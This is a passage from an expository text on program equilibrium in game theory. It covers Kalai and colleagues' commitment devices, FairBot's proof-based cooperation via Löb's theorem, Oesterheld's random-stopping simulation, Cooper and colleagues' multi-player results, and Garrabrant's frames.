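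Kalai and colleagues use such devices to prove a *folk theorem*, a kind of result that describes all the payoffs players can get in equilibrium. They show that each game with two players and finitely many acts has a single set of devices with which the players can get, in some equilibrium, the payoffs of any *individually rational* joint plan, including plans that use a shared lottery. A plan is individually rational if each player expects at least as much from it as she could get if her opponent tried to keep her payoff as low as possible.

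The devices are also *voluntary*. A player may choose any act without committing herself, and her opponent's device can't respond to which act she chose.

To see how this works, take a game in which each player can fight or give way.

| | Bob fights | Bob gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Ann fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Ann gives way | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player can get 2 by fighting, whatever the other does. A fair lottery over who gives way would be worth 5 to each, but it needs a coin toss that neither player can rig. In Kalai and colleagues' construction, each player has a device and gives it a lottery, a fallback act, and a number from 0 to 1. If both players name the same lottery, the devices add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. In the fair lottery, Bob gives way if the result is at most 0.5, and Ann gives way otherwise. If Bob picks his number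 at random, the result is random whatever number Ann picks, so she can't improve her chances. If she names a different lottery, both devices use their fallback acts, and since Bob's is "fight", she gets at most 2.

The proof uses infinitely many devices, though a finite set can approximate the same payoffs as closely as we like. Kalai and colleagues say the method extends to more players if the players punishing a deviator can coordinate. They describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life, so the theorem shows what conditional commitments could achieve but doesn't establish which commitments people can actually make.

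### Cooperating if there is a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) again uses conditions on what the opponent does, but replaces "if you cooperate" with "if it is provable that you cooperate". Its program FairBot searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. If the axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

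It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do against each other. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and two players who simply copy each other could equally well both cooperate or both defect. Call the programs F₁ and F₂, let A be "F₁ cooperates", and let B be "F₂ cooperates".

1. If B is provable, F₁ finds the proof and cooperates, so A is true. Likewise, if A is provable, B is true.
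2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable. By step 1, both are true.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. The axioms can prove this, because it follows from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same text. They can even be written in different programming languages, a difference that would make two CliqueBots defect against each other.

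FairBot is a copier that acts on proofs. A similar version of Bob's policy defects if it is provable that the opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. The fixed-point theorem described earlier implies that this pair also has a definite outcome, which we can find by working through the stages as before.

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
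| Opposing program | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

FairBot defects and its opponent cooperates, so the opponent succeeds in doing the opposite of what FairBot does. FairBot fails to copy its opponent because the axioms can't prove that the opponent cooperates, even though it does.

If Bob's program instead cooperates if and only if it is *provable* that its opponent defects, the same method shows that both programs defect. This time FairBot matches its opponent, and Bob's program fails to do the opposite of FairBot. Both versions of Bob's program are reasonable translations of "do the opposite", but they lead to different outcomes.

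A real program can't search through every proof, but Barasz and colleagues point out that two FairBots still cooperate if they check all proofs up to a large enough length. Such programs can be hard to predict, even when they are certain to halt. Duclaux and colleagues prove what happens when a length-limited FairBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. This had been an open problem, and they checked their proofs by computer.

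### Simulating an opponent and stopping at random

Proofs may be impractical if the opponent is hard to analyse, as a large neural network is. Running the opponent to see what it does is easier, provided that the programs don't simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) prevents this by having each program cooperate with a small probability ε without simulating anything. Otherwise, the program simulates its opponent and copies the result.

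If ε is 5%, each simulation has a 5% chance of being the last when two of these programs meet, so the chance that a chain continues past 100 simulations is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The chain ends with probability 1. The last program in it cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate. The drawback is that the program also cooperates 5% of the time with an opponent that always defects.

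Random stopping also gives Ann and Bob's policies an outcome. Suppose each of their programs cooperates outright 5% of the time. Otherwise, Ann's copies a simulation of Bob's, and Bob's does the opposite of a simulation of Ann's. If *a* and *b* are their probabilities of cooperating, then

*a* = 0.05 + 0.95*b*

*b* = 0.05 + 0.95(1 − *a*)

which gives *a* ≈ 0.53 and *b* ≈ 0.50. Ann's act matches Bob's only about half the time. There is no contradiction because each program responds to a simulation of the other, and the simulation may choose differently from the real program.

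Oesterheld's method is harder to use with three players, because if each program simulates both of the others, every simulation starts 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 new ones on average, and their number tends to grow. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving the programs a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If there are none, it acts at once. If there are three, it simulates the players with one, two and three numbers removed from the front of the list. The simulated programs have fewer numbers to count, so the simulations here can be at most three layers deep. The same simulation may come up many times, but the programs can store and reuse its result.

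If all the programs read the same random list, they can achieve any payoffs that the players could get by coordinating, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could hold her to. This is no longer true without a shared list. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, unless both of them hire a lawyer, in which case everybody gets 9. A pirate can defect three-quarters of the time in a way that each of the other programs detects in only three-quarters of its own runs. Because those programs randomise separately, they don't always punish him together, and he averages more than 10 however they respond. So sharing all 30 pieces equally isn't an equilibrium for programs without a shared list.

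### What Ann could do depends on what Bob could do

Even if Ann could copy Bob and Bob could oppose Ann, it doesn't follow that both could happen at once. Likewise, I could spend noon tomorrow in London, and I could spend it in Paris, but I couldn't do both. The case of Ann and Bob is more surprising because the policies belong to different people, and we tend to assume we can list each person's options separately.

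Garrabrant's frames show why we can't always do so. Let the rows be Ann's choices and the columns be the policies Bob might follow. Each cell gives Ann's act, then Bob's, with C for "cooperate" and D for "defect".

| | Bob always cooperates | Bob always defects | Bob opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | C, C | C, D | C, D |
| Ann defects | D, C | D, D | D, C |
| Ann copies | C, C | D, D | no possible world |

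With only the first two columns, the table can include a row where Ann copies Bob. If we also add a row where she does the opposite, whether Bob cooperates is observable for her, in Garrabrant's sense. Once we add the last column, where whether Bob cooperates depends on what Ann does, it is no longer observable, and we can't complete the row where she copies him. Ann loses that option even though her own skill and knowledge haven't changed.

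We could instead keep the row where Ann copies and remove the column where Bob opposes. Each table is consistent, but no consistent table contains both policies. To choose between the tables, we need to know more about the situation, such as who acts last or whose device can respond to the other's. Policies that don't depend on the other player's act, such as "always cooperate", fit into either table.

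Cooper and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of equilibrium. Each player's program must do at least as well as every alternative that halts with probability 1 against the other players' submitted programs. So if Bob submits a different program, Ann may have a different set of programs to compare.
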